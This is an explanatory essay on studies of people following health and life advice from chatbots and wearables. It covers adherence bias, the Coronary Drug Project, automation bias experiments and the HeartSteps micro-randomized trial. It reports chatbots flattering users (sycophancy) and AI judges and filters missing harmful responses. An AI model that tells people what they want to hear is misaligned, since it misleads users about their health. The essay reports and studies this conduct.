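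The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models may be more persuasive, and they may also give better advice, but not necessarily. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared answers to people who had asked for well-being advice online. They rated GPT-4o above its successor, GPT-5, on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

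### Three quarters said they followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby group had advice to follow because the chatbot made suggestions in their conversations too, about 0.4 per exchange.

Neither figure measures the effect of advice on behaviour, because some people who followed the advice might have done the same without the conversation. The hobby group doesn't show what people would have done without the advice, because its members received different suggestions and nobody asked whether they had made the same changes as the advice groups.

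A different trial could measure the effect of the advice directly. The chatbot would draft advice for every participant, but only a random half would see it, and the researchers would later ask both groups what they had done.

Participants also answered only yes or no. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who tried one of them once could honestly say yes. People who reported following the advice had received more suggestions per message than people who didn't, and the advice groups had received more than the hobby group. Some of the 16-point gap between the groups may therefore be due to how many suggestions people received. In the first SleepCoacher study, undergraduates reported on each tip separately and said they had followed just under half.

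These results are self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, the rate of following the advice is high for people who knew it came from an LLM and had been told to treat it with caution.

People reported following the advice most often on health (73.0%), followed by relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers must have counted people differently in the topic analysis, and the differences between topics are more informative than the levels. Younger people, religious people, frequent chatbot users and those who found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it. In an exploratory analysis, people also reported following advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. These associations don't establish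 cause, since a person's manner could influence both how the chatbot talks to them and what they do afterwards.

### What personal information added

Of the three settings, only personal information clearly affected adherence. It raised the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one more person following the advice for every 24 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The trial assigned the personalized version at random, so this is stronger evidence than the associations with age or flattery.

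The 4-point difference is the effect of adding a background profile to a conversation that was already personal. Even without the profile, the chatbot was given the topic and one of the person's answers, and the person then spent 20 minutes explaining the problem. An app that replaced a leaflet with a conversation might have a larger effect.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalization could have a larger effect in ordinary use, because consumer chatbots can draw on many earlier conversations. A newer trial from Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. One version of the chatbot had no stored information about the user, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had summaries of the user's earlier conversations.

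After the first conversation, people with either personalized version reported following the advice less than people with the plain version did. The researchers suggest that users may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them so soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. But both personalized versions had the same instructions on how to personalize their answers, and Akbulut and colleagues note that the wording of those instructions may account for the difference.

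Uptake then rose from day to day in all three groups, and by the fifth day the questionnaire group had closed about half of its initial gap. People gave these ratings right after each conversation, before they had much time to act, so they are closer to intentions than to behaviour. The two trials suggest that personalization has a modest effect on adherence, which depends on how developers implement it. If people become more willing to take advice as they use a chatbot, the single conversation in the UK trial may understate how readily regular users follow one.

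### Severe problems and high stakes

Most people said they followed the chatbot's advice, whether their problem was minor or serious. Luettgau and colleagues measured severity by combining each person's own rating of the problem with an LLM's rating of the conversation. Adherence was highest for problems of moderate severity and lowest for the most severe ones, where 62% still said they had followed the advice.

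An LLM also graded the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Adherence fell only slightly as the stakes rose, which could be due to chance, and it stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. There is little evidence about the most drastic advice. The researchers left seven people in the top category off their graph because there were too few to average reliably.

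The researchers reasonably worry that users don't become more careful when a mistake would do more harm, but the result doesn't establish this. Following high-stakes advice as often as other advice is a mistake only if the high-stakes advice is less reliable, and most of the advice in this trial was probably sound. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to see a doctor, for example, the stakes are high and he should follow the advice.

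One reason is that the researchers filtered the chatbot's messages. A smaller AI model, trained on experts' ratings, checked each message before the participant saw it and triggered a new one if it detected harm. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. The true number could be higher because the estimate excludes harmful messages the filter missed. The experts who rated the training examples also often disagreed about what was harmful.

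Consumer chatbots may not have a filter like this one, so their advice could be worse. Other researchers have deliberately given people wrong advice to study whether they follow it as readily.

### No better than a chat about hobbies

The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, just after it and at follow-up. They combined answers to 90 questions about mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into one score, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

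Just after the conversation, people in the advice groups scored 0.09 units lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. This may only be because a hobby is more pleasant to talk about than a bad job. At the follow-up, the advice groups scored 0.02 units lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage of the advice over the hobby chat is likely to be very small.

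The researchers also found that about 6 to 8% of people scored noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression and anxiety at the follow-up than at the first session. The rates were similar in every group, including the hobby group, which served as the control, so there is no sign that the advice caused the decline.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how advice compares with no conversation. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* accurately reports that the trial found no lasting benefit, but its headline goes further than the result.

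Measuring general well-being can also miss benefits of the advice. Someone who cuts down on alcohol may have lower blood pressure after three weeks but feel no happier, and someone who applies for a better job may still be waiting for a reply. The trial tested whether people felt better, but didn't measure fitness, blood pressure or any other physical result.

At follow-up, people whose chatbot had personal information about them scored only 0.05 units higher than people whose chatbot didn't, and no higher than the hobby group. Extra adherence is unlikely to explain the difference, because personal information led only about 4 more people per 100 to follow the advice. Each of those 4 would have had to gain about 1.2 units to raise the average by 0.05, which is more than ten times the difference between followers and non-followers in the trial. The information may have made the advice more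 suitable for everyone who followed it, or made the conversation more pleasant, and chance could also have contributed. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which letting a chatbot remember past conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health.

### Followers felt better in both groups

Although the advice groups as a whole did no better than the hobby group, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't. A company that looked only at its own users might take this as proof that its advice works. But the same thing happened in the hobby group:

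| Followers' advantage over non-followers | Advice groups | Hobby group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in well-being just after the conversation | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Change in well-being two to three weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Agreement that the advice made them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The researchers took the measurement in the first row within minutes of the conversation, before anyone had had a chance to go for a walk or call a friend. People who would later report following the advice already felt better than the others, and acting on the advice can't have caused that difference. This early advantage was nearly half the size of the later one in the advice groups, and about three quarters in the hobby group.

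Useless advice can produce the same pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people receive a tip that does nothing. Half of them are having an easy month, and their well-being rises by 2 points for that reason alone. The other half are having a hard month and don't improve. People with more time are more likely to follow tips, so 450 of the first 500 follow this one, compared with 300 of the second 500.

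Overall, 750 people (75%) follow the tip. Of these, 450 are having an easy month, so the followers improve by 1.2 points on average. Only 50 of the 250 non-followers are having an easy month, so that group improves by 0.4 points on average. The followers improve by 0.8 points more than the non-followers, even though the tip has no effect.

Luettgau and colleagues offer explanations of this kind, including that some people are more ready than others to change their lives. They also consider whether following almost any suggestion is good for people, whatever its subject, from sleep to chess. Their randomized comparison can't rule that out, because even if following a suggestion raised well-being by 0.11 units, the 16 extra followers per 100 people in the advice groups would raise those groups' average by only about 0.02, too little for the trial to detect.

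The same bias may help explain why the most faithful users of SleepCoacher, Sleepio and ZOE's programme also had the best results.

### The placebo that seemed to save lives

The classic demonstration of this bias comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. It tested several drugs against a placebo, including clofibrate, which alters the level of fats in the blood. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the share of men who died within five years:

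| | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of their pills | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took fewer | 24.6% | 28.2% |
| All | 18.2% | 19.4% |

The bottom row, which compares the randomly assigned groups, shows little or no benefit from clofibrate. In the clofibrate column, the risk of death was 39% lower among people who took the drug properly than among those who didn't. That isn't good evidence that the drug works, because the risk was 46% lower among people who took the placebo properly than among those who didn't.

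About a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. To join the trial, every man had to take at least 80% of his placebo pills in a two-month test. Many of those who later fell behind may therefore have done so because something in their lives had changed, such as their health.

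Other trials have found the same pattern. In an aspirin trial, 5.1% of the men and women who regularly took their placebo died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo faithfully had better outcomes for car and workplace accidents. A placebo doesn't make anyone a safer driver, but careful people may both take their pills and drive safely.

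Adherence can also accompany worse outcomes. The James Lind Library also describes an analysis of several trials in which people who faithfully took a harmful drug had nearly three times the odds of dying. The drug's harm outweighed whatever advantage careful people usually have. The same could happen to the most diligent users of an app that gives harmful advice.

The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who was offered the treatment with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they took it. Like grouping SleepBandits users' nights by what the app told them to do, this preserves the randomization but dilutes the effect. For an app, it estimates the effect of offering people the advice, but a user wants to know what will happen if she follows it.

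### Whether adjustment can remove the bias

Researchers have long tried to answer that second question by adjusting for differences between people who follow a treatment and those who don't. The original analysis of the Coronary Drug Project adjusted for 40 baseline characteristics, and the gap in the placebo group barely changed. Many took this as evidence that adjustment can't make such comparisons reliable.

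Murray and Hernán (2018) disagree. Hernán had also led the reanalysis of the nurses' hormone data. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, they argue that the earlier adjustment missed what happened to the men after the trial began. A man whose heart gets worse may stop taking his pills and is also more likely to die. Doctors in the trial recorded the men's health and checked their pill bottles every four months, so Murray and Hernán could adjust for these changes.

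They did this by giving some men more weight than others. Suppose 100 men get sicker during a trial and 100 stay well, and 25 of the sicker men and 80 of the healthier men keep taking their placebo. If 40% of the sicker men and 10% of the healthier men die, whether or not they keep taking it, the death rate is 17% among the 105 men who continued and 34% among the 95 who stopped.

Weighting corrects this by counting each of the 25 sicker men who kept going as four men, so that they represent all 100 sicker men. Each of the 80 healthier men who kept going counts as 1.25, so that they represent all 100 healthier men. The weighted death rate among the men who kept going is 25%. Weighting the men who stopped in the same way also gives 25%, so the placebo no longer appears to have a benefit.

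In the real data, an earlier analysis by Murray and Hernán reduced the gap in deaths from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Their 2018 analysis used a more natural definition of adherence, and its main estimate of the gap was almost exactly zero. But the interval, from about −12 to 13 points, is wide enough to include the original gap, so the earlier result is more convincing.

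This is good evidence that the placebo gap came mostly from differences in health and habits that researchers can measure. Whether the method would work for a coaching app depends on what the app records. A wearable collects far more data than a clinic visit every four months, and it might detect an illness that makes someone stop exercising. It is less likely to detect a new baby or a deadline. The UK trial had no such records between its two sessions.

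As with the nurses' data, the researchers could check their result against a known answer, because a placebo shouldn't affect whether anyone dies of heart disease. A company that adjusts for its users' motivation has no known answer to check its result against.

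## When the advice or the reading is wrong

In the UK trial, a filter removed most of the potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, so they had few errors to notice. Other researchers have deliberately shown people wrong answers or false readings from a watch. Many participants missed the errors, and some judged less accurately or felt worse as a result. But people also turn down good advice from AI, and making them more suspicious could lead them to reject more of it.

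### Acting on errors and missing omissions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as the coffee drinker would if she believed the 44-minute figure. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a man with a breathing disorder that his watch doesn't detect might ignore his exhaustion because the watch gives him a good sleep score every morning.

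*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses "cognitive deference" to describe a clinician giving an AI's recommendation more weight than their own assessment. Whether this is appropriate depends on how good the recommendation is and the grounds for accepting it. Someone who knows little about skin cancer should usually defer to a program that is right five times out of six. High trust alone is therefore not evidence of automation bias. To identify that bias, researchers have to compare how people respond to right and wrong output.

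### Trust in accurate and inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared doctors' answers to medical questions with AI answers of high and low accuracy. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 online participants, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors. Each participant read ten answers.

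In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were just as confident when they were wrong. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without being told the source, imagining that they were the patient:

| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
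| Found it trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers slightly more than the inaccurate ones, so they may have had a weak ability to tell them apart. However, neither this difference nor any other between the accurate and inaccurate answers was statistically significant.

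"Inaccurate" is also too strong a word for some of these answers. An answer fell into the low group if three of the four doctors rated it "maybe", meaning the information was debatable or depended on the situation, even if the fourth found it fully accurate. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors, who rated answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between those from the AI and those from HealthTap doctors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that untrained people struggle to judge the accuracy of a short medical answer by reading it, but weaker evidence that they would follow dangerous advice.

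People did better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. On average, 58% rejected the five inaccurate answers, 23% accepted them, and the rest were neutral. Acceptance ranged from 11% for an answer about heartburn to 36% for one about a headache with disturbed vision. But the researchers had asked an AI to write inaccurate answers, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than errors in ordinary replies. They also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

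### A good explanation for a wrong answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether the mark on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. For each participant, an AI program classified ten photographs correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see its verdict with only a confidence figure, or with one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to people's accuracy, or took away:

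| What accompanied the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Map of the areas that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's explanations made people more likely to follow the program whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the confidence figure alone, the explanations added 4.8 points when the program was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate program, the explanations would do more harm than good if that program was right less than about 58% of the time. Nobody knows whether tips drawn from a short personal log are right that often.

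According to one explanation, the two halves of a mole didn't match, which is a warning sign of melanoma. The mole did look irregular, but it was harmless. A participant who checked the explanation against the photograph would have found it at least partly true. The coffee message is similarly convincing because the user can check her log and see that she did sleep less on coffee nights.

Wrong diagnoses from the AI barely affected 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise. However, without help the doctors listed the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to abandon. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more, which is better evidence for the researchers' explanation.

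Lay people who were right only when the AI was right had been less accurate before seeing its verdict (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for other lay people). The people who most need help may therefore be the easiest to mislead. But part of the gap comes from how the group was defined, because a less skilled person is more likely to get both of the photographs the AI misclassified wrong even without the AI's influence.

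### Right answers that never reach the user

People can also get poor results from a chatbot without trusting it too much. In an Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 members of the public tried to identify the conditions described in medical scenarios. As summarized in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the LLMs identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

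This happened because information got lost between the user and the model. Over-trust is a poor explanation, because a person who passed on the whole scenario and believed the reply would usually have been right. But a person has to decide which symptoms to mention, and then pick the right suggestion out of the reply. If people gave the model enough information 60% of the time, the model then named the right condition 94.9% of the time, and people recognized it in 60% of those replies, they would end up with the right condition in about 34% of cases (0.60 × 0.949 × 0.60). The two 60% figures are invented, but they show how modest losses at each step can produce a large gap.

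In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany how urgently someone with certain symptoms needed care, before and after showing them advice. The researchers got this advice by entering the symptoms themselves, instead of relying on participants to describe them. Advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT's advice, the share hardly changed (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Forgotten symptoms can't be the reason, so either ChatGPT's advice was no better than people's own judgment or they didn't make good use of it.

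Models don't always point out that a request is missing information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off the second half of a user's last message. When GPT-5.5 received a shortened request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, it wrote a detailed plan without mentioning that key information might be missing. A user who trusts the plan may not think of what it leaves out.

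An obvious improvement is for the chatbot to ask questions before giving advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot designed to ask for context over the ordinary version of the same model, though this doesn't establish that they got better answers. Data from a connected wearable can also supply facts that users forget, such as how they slept last week.

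### Step counts that were 40% too low or too high

A wrong reading can do harm even without advice. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, lent Apple Watches to 162 adults for five weeks. The watch showed no step count in the first week. After that, it showed counts that all the participants believed were real. The counts were accurate for one group, lowered by 40% for another and raised by 40% for a third. A fourth group saw accurate counts and also watched short videos about the benefits of viewing everyday activity as good exercise.

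These are the average changes from the first week, or from a first laboratory visit, to the later measurements:

| | Accurate | Lowered | Raised | Accurate plus videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual steps a day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Resting pulse (beats a minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

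Inaccurately low counts did not lead people to walk more. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, those who saw low ones came to see their activity as less adequate, had worse mental health and lower self-esteem, and reported eating more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables. Inflated counts had little effect, perhaps because they didn't make people much more satisfied with their activity than accurate counts did.

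The researchers also report that low counts raised pulse and blood pressure, but the evidence for this is weak. Pulse rose almost as much in the group shown inflated counts, which should have had the opposite effect if discouragement were the cause. More than half of the gap in blood pressure came from a fall in the group shown accurate counts, and the fourth group, which also saw accurate counts, had no such fall. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the study did not correct for testing many outcomes. Zahrt and colleagues call all their results preliminary. The effects on mood and diet form a more consistent pattern, but they were self-reported.

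The trial also gives a rough idea of how many people notice a large error. Only 11 participants strongly suspected that their count was wrong, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis but kept 80 others with false counts. Seven of the 11 had broken the rules by using another tracking app or comparing counts with friends, which gave them a second source to check against. The others had little basis for judging their counts, because the researchers had recruited people with limited experience of trackers.

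### False news about last night's sleep

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave false sleep readings to 63 people with insomnia. Each participant wore a movement-tracking watch that displayed a randomly assigned report of good or bad sleep when they got up. By the evening, those told they had slept badly felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more sleepy or fatigued (by 0.55) than those told they had slept well.

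On a test of sustained attention, the groups differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The false report clearly changed how tired people felt, but there is no good evidence that it changed how well they concentrated. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.6 standard deviations.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia good or bad feedback about their sleep on three mornings. Bad feedback led to more negative thoughts during the day, although the participants' movements at night indicated that they had slept equally well before good and bad feedback.

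Healthy sleepers may be less sensitive to false scores than people with insomnia. In a pilot study, *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, a single false low score had no effect on anxiety, racing thoughts at bedtime or how well people said they slept. The pilot measured different outcomes from the insomnia experiments, so the results don't directly conflict. People who already worry about their sleep have more reason to buy a sleep tracker, and a bad score seems to affect them more.

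### Why users can't check advice about their future health

Bad health advice is usually hard to recognize, because people who follow it can't compare how their lives went with how they would have gone otherwise.

A person can follow health advice for ten years and learn very little about whether it was right. Suppose a woman is advised to adopt a habit that would lower her ten-year risk of heart disease from 5% to 4% if the advice is right, and do nothing if it is wrong. She thinks the two are equally likely. If she adopts the habit and hasn't developed heart disease ten years later, her confidence in the advice should rise only from 50% to 50.3%, because that outcome was 96% likely if the advice was right and 95% likely if it was wrong. If she develops heart disease, her confidence should fall only to 44%.

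Effects on sleep or energy appear sooner, but they can still be hard to check. The insomnia experiments show that a reading can influence the feelings a person would use to check it. If an app advises someone to give up late coffee and then shows a better sleep score, the score itself may make them feel more rested, so the advice can seem to work even if it didn't help.

Users have little reason to stay alert when they don't see a chatbot fail. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes the risk of "learned dependency", in which people who find a chatbot convenient gradually put less effort into evaluating its answers.

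### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he developed hallucinations and tried to escape, and doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

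Once the patient had improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and its toxic effects include psychosis. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

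The poisoning is certain, but the chatbot's part in it depends on the man's account, because his doctors couldn't get the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have read a correct statement about chemistry or cleaning and applied it to food. His case therefore involves a factual error or missing context, not confounding. He made an error of commission by eating bromide, and probably one of omission too, if he took the lack of a warning as a sign that it was safe.

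A single case can't show how often such injuries happen. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by citing its terms, which say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

### People also discount advice from AI

Many people distrust a recommendation because software produced it, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow advice from a chatbot than from a doctor. They also trusted a doctor less if they learned the doctor had used AI for the diagnosis. Denecke and Gabarron cite research suggesting that people may rely heavily on software at first but quickly lose trust when they notice an error.

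In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants rated answers that were randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "AI" label lowered trust in accurate AI answers, which averaged 4.10 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.55 under the "doctor" label. The label made no clear difference for inaccurate answers, so labelling answers as AI did not clearly protect anyone from bad advice. It also had no significant effect on whether participants said they would follow the advice.

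Some people probably also ignored good advice in the trial by Kopka and colleagues. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, so people who always followed it would have been right about 70% of the time, but participants who saw its advice were right 64.5% of the time. In separate interviews with 24 people, some said they generally mistrusted such tools or feared being misdiagnosed.

Most of the evidence for algorithm aversion concerns what people say they would do. Participants in the UK trial knew they were talking to an AI, but most reported following even its high-stakes advice. People may prefer a doctor but still follow a chatbot when it is the only adviser available.

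### Remedies and their costs

A general disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add, but it seems to do little. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Tentative wording also made little difference, since participants generally still thought the chatbot sounded confident. The survey didn't vary these features independently or randomize the order of the answers, so it is only weak evidence against disclaimers and tentative wording.

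A warning that worked would also discourage people from following good advice. Suppose 100 people each receive a tip, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad, and a warning lowers the share who follow their tip from 75% to 65%, for good and bad tips alike. The warning would stop one person from following a bad tip and nine from following a good one. It is worthwhile only if following a bad tip does more than nine times as much harm as following a good tip does good.

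Stating how uncertain a particular claim is should work better, because people can then see when to be careful. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu argued that a health AI should sometimes say, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." For the coffee drinker, an app could add that most of her coffee nights were also stressful. But the app would need data on her stress, and a confidence figure doesn't help if it is high and the answer is wrong.

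A second AI can also check the first, but it can miss the same errors. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* compared four AI judges with a panel of the study's author and two clinicians. The panel found 23 of 50 responses inappropriate, and each AI judge approved 10 to 16 of those. The strictest judge also rejected four responses the panel accepted.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's verdict. About half of their participants did this, while the rest saw the verdict first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But seeing the verdict first raised the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 percentage points among doctors who received LLM explanations and about 8 points among lay people, though the increase among lay people could be due to chance. The researchers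 recommend answering first, at least for clinicians.

Giving their own answer before seeing the advice takes people extra effort, and may make them less willing to change that answer. For everyday advice, the extra effort could be small. Before showing its tip, a sleep app could ask the user what she thinks is keeping her awake. If she drinks coffee but answers that it is her deadlines, she will have another explanation in mind when the app names coffee as the cause.

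## HeartSteps: randomizing each prompt

The UK trial couldn't show how many people would have made the same changes without the chatbot's advice. The designers of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, measured the effect of a simpler kind of advice, short prompts. In their micro-randomized trial (MRT), each person was randomly assigned several times a day to get a prompt or no prompt, and a wristband counted the steps that followed.

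Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in 2015 in *Micro-Randomized Trials*. They argued that an ordinary randomized trial can show whether an app works as a whole, but not which of its prompts work or when.

### Five chances a day

HeartSteps enrolled 44 adults for six weeks. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers set it up.

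The researchers first chose the decision points, the moments when the app could send a prompt. They originally planned one for every waking minute. But earlier data showed that people's step counts varied most around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon and the evening commute, and after dinner. This suggested that people had the most room to walk more at those times, so the researchers settled on these five periods and let each participant pick the exact times. With 44 people, 42 days and 5 decision points a day, there were 9,240 possible decision points.

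The app did not randomize at all of these times, because a prompt would sometimes be unsafe or pointless. Participants counted as unavailable if their phone's sensors suggested they might be driving, if they were walking or had been active in the past 90 seconds, or if they had switched prompts off for a few hours. The app then sent nothing, and the analysis left those times out. The results therefore don't apply to people while they are driving or riding a bus, which the sensors couldn't tell apart.

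At each remaining decision point, the app had a 40% chance of sending nothing, a 30% chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, and a 30% chance of suggesting a way to sit less that took a minute or two. Klasnja and colleagues had planned to send prompts 40% of the time, or about two a day. But in pilot tests, people missed about one prompt a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat pocket. The researchers therefore raised the rate to 60%, expecting people to receive three prompts a day and see two.

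The proximal outcome, measured soon after a prompt, was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Five minutes might be too short for someone to put on their shoes and start walking, while over an hour, other walking could obscure the effect of a two-minute stroll. The distal outcome, which the programme ultimately aims to improve, was long-term physical activity.

The app also recorded the context of each decision point, including the weather and the person's location. It used this information to tailor the wording of each prompt, and the researchers could later use it to check whether prompts worked better in some places than others.

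As in an N-of-1 trial, randomization should make rain, deadlines and good moods about equally common whether or not a prompt is sent. But an MRT combines many people's results to estimate an average effect.

### One departure from the schedule

At every decision point there are two step counts of interest: the one that would follow a prompt and the one that would follow no prompt. Only one of them can happen, so nobody can observe the effect of a single prompt on a single person. The trial can estimate the average difference, which Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, defined in a form that suits repeated prompts. Researchers now call it the causal excursion effect:

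effect = E[ Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | I = 1, S = s ]

Y is the number of steps in the 30 minutes after the decision point. A 1 means the app sends a prompt, a 0 means it doesn't, and "past" is all the prompts the person has received so far. E is the average over moments that meet the conditions after the vertical bar. I = 1 limits the average to moments when the person was available, and S = s limits it to those in a chosen context, such as being at home. Leaving out S gives the average over all contexts.

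An "excursion" is a departure from the trial's schedule. The person follows the schedule up to a certain moment, then departs from it once by either getting a prompt or not getting one. The effect is therefore not the difference between living with prompts and living without them.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the schedule. One more prompt could help someone who gets one every other day and still pays attention, but do nothing for someone who gets four a day and has stopped looking. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting a trial's estimated effect together with how often it sent prompts. According to Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, designers can use this dependence to decide whether to send more or fewer prompts in a given context than the trial did.

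### What weighting and centring do

If the chance of a prompt is always the same, researchers can simply compare average steps with and without one. Some apps, however, send more prompts when they expect a good response, which makes the two kinds of moments different from the start. Boruvka and colleagues developed an estimator for this situation, called weighted and centred least squares. It finds the values of α and β that make the following as small as possible, added up over all people and decision points:

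I × W × [Y − Zα − (A − q)Sβ]²

A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't. Zα is a forecast of the person's steps based on facts known beforehand, such as their steps in the previous half hour. β is the effect of a prompt. S is 1 when the researchers want a single average effect. The analyst picks q, a reference probability such as 0.5. If the app sent a prompt, the weight W is q divided by the actual probability of a prompt. If it didn't, W is (1 − q) divided by the actual probability of no prompt.

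Suppose an app sends prompts at 80% of a woman's free moments but only 20% of her busy ones:

| | Prompts sent | Average steps | No prompt | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free moments (100) | 80 | 360 | 20 | 300 |
| Busy moments (100) | 20 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

A prompt adds 60 steps when she is free and 20 when she is busy, or 40 on average. But a simple comparison gives 312 steps with a prompt and 140 without, a difference of 172. Most of that difference is due to confounding, because the app prompts her more often when she is free, and she walks more at those times even without a prompt.

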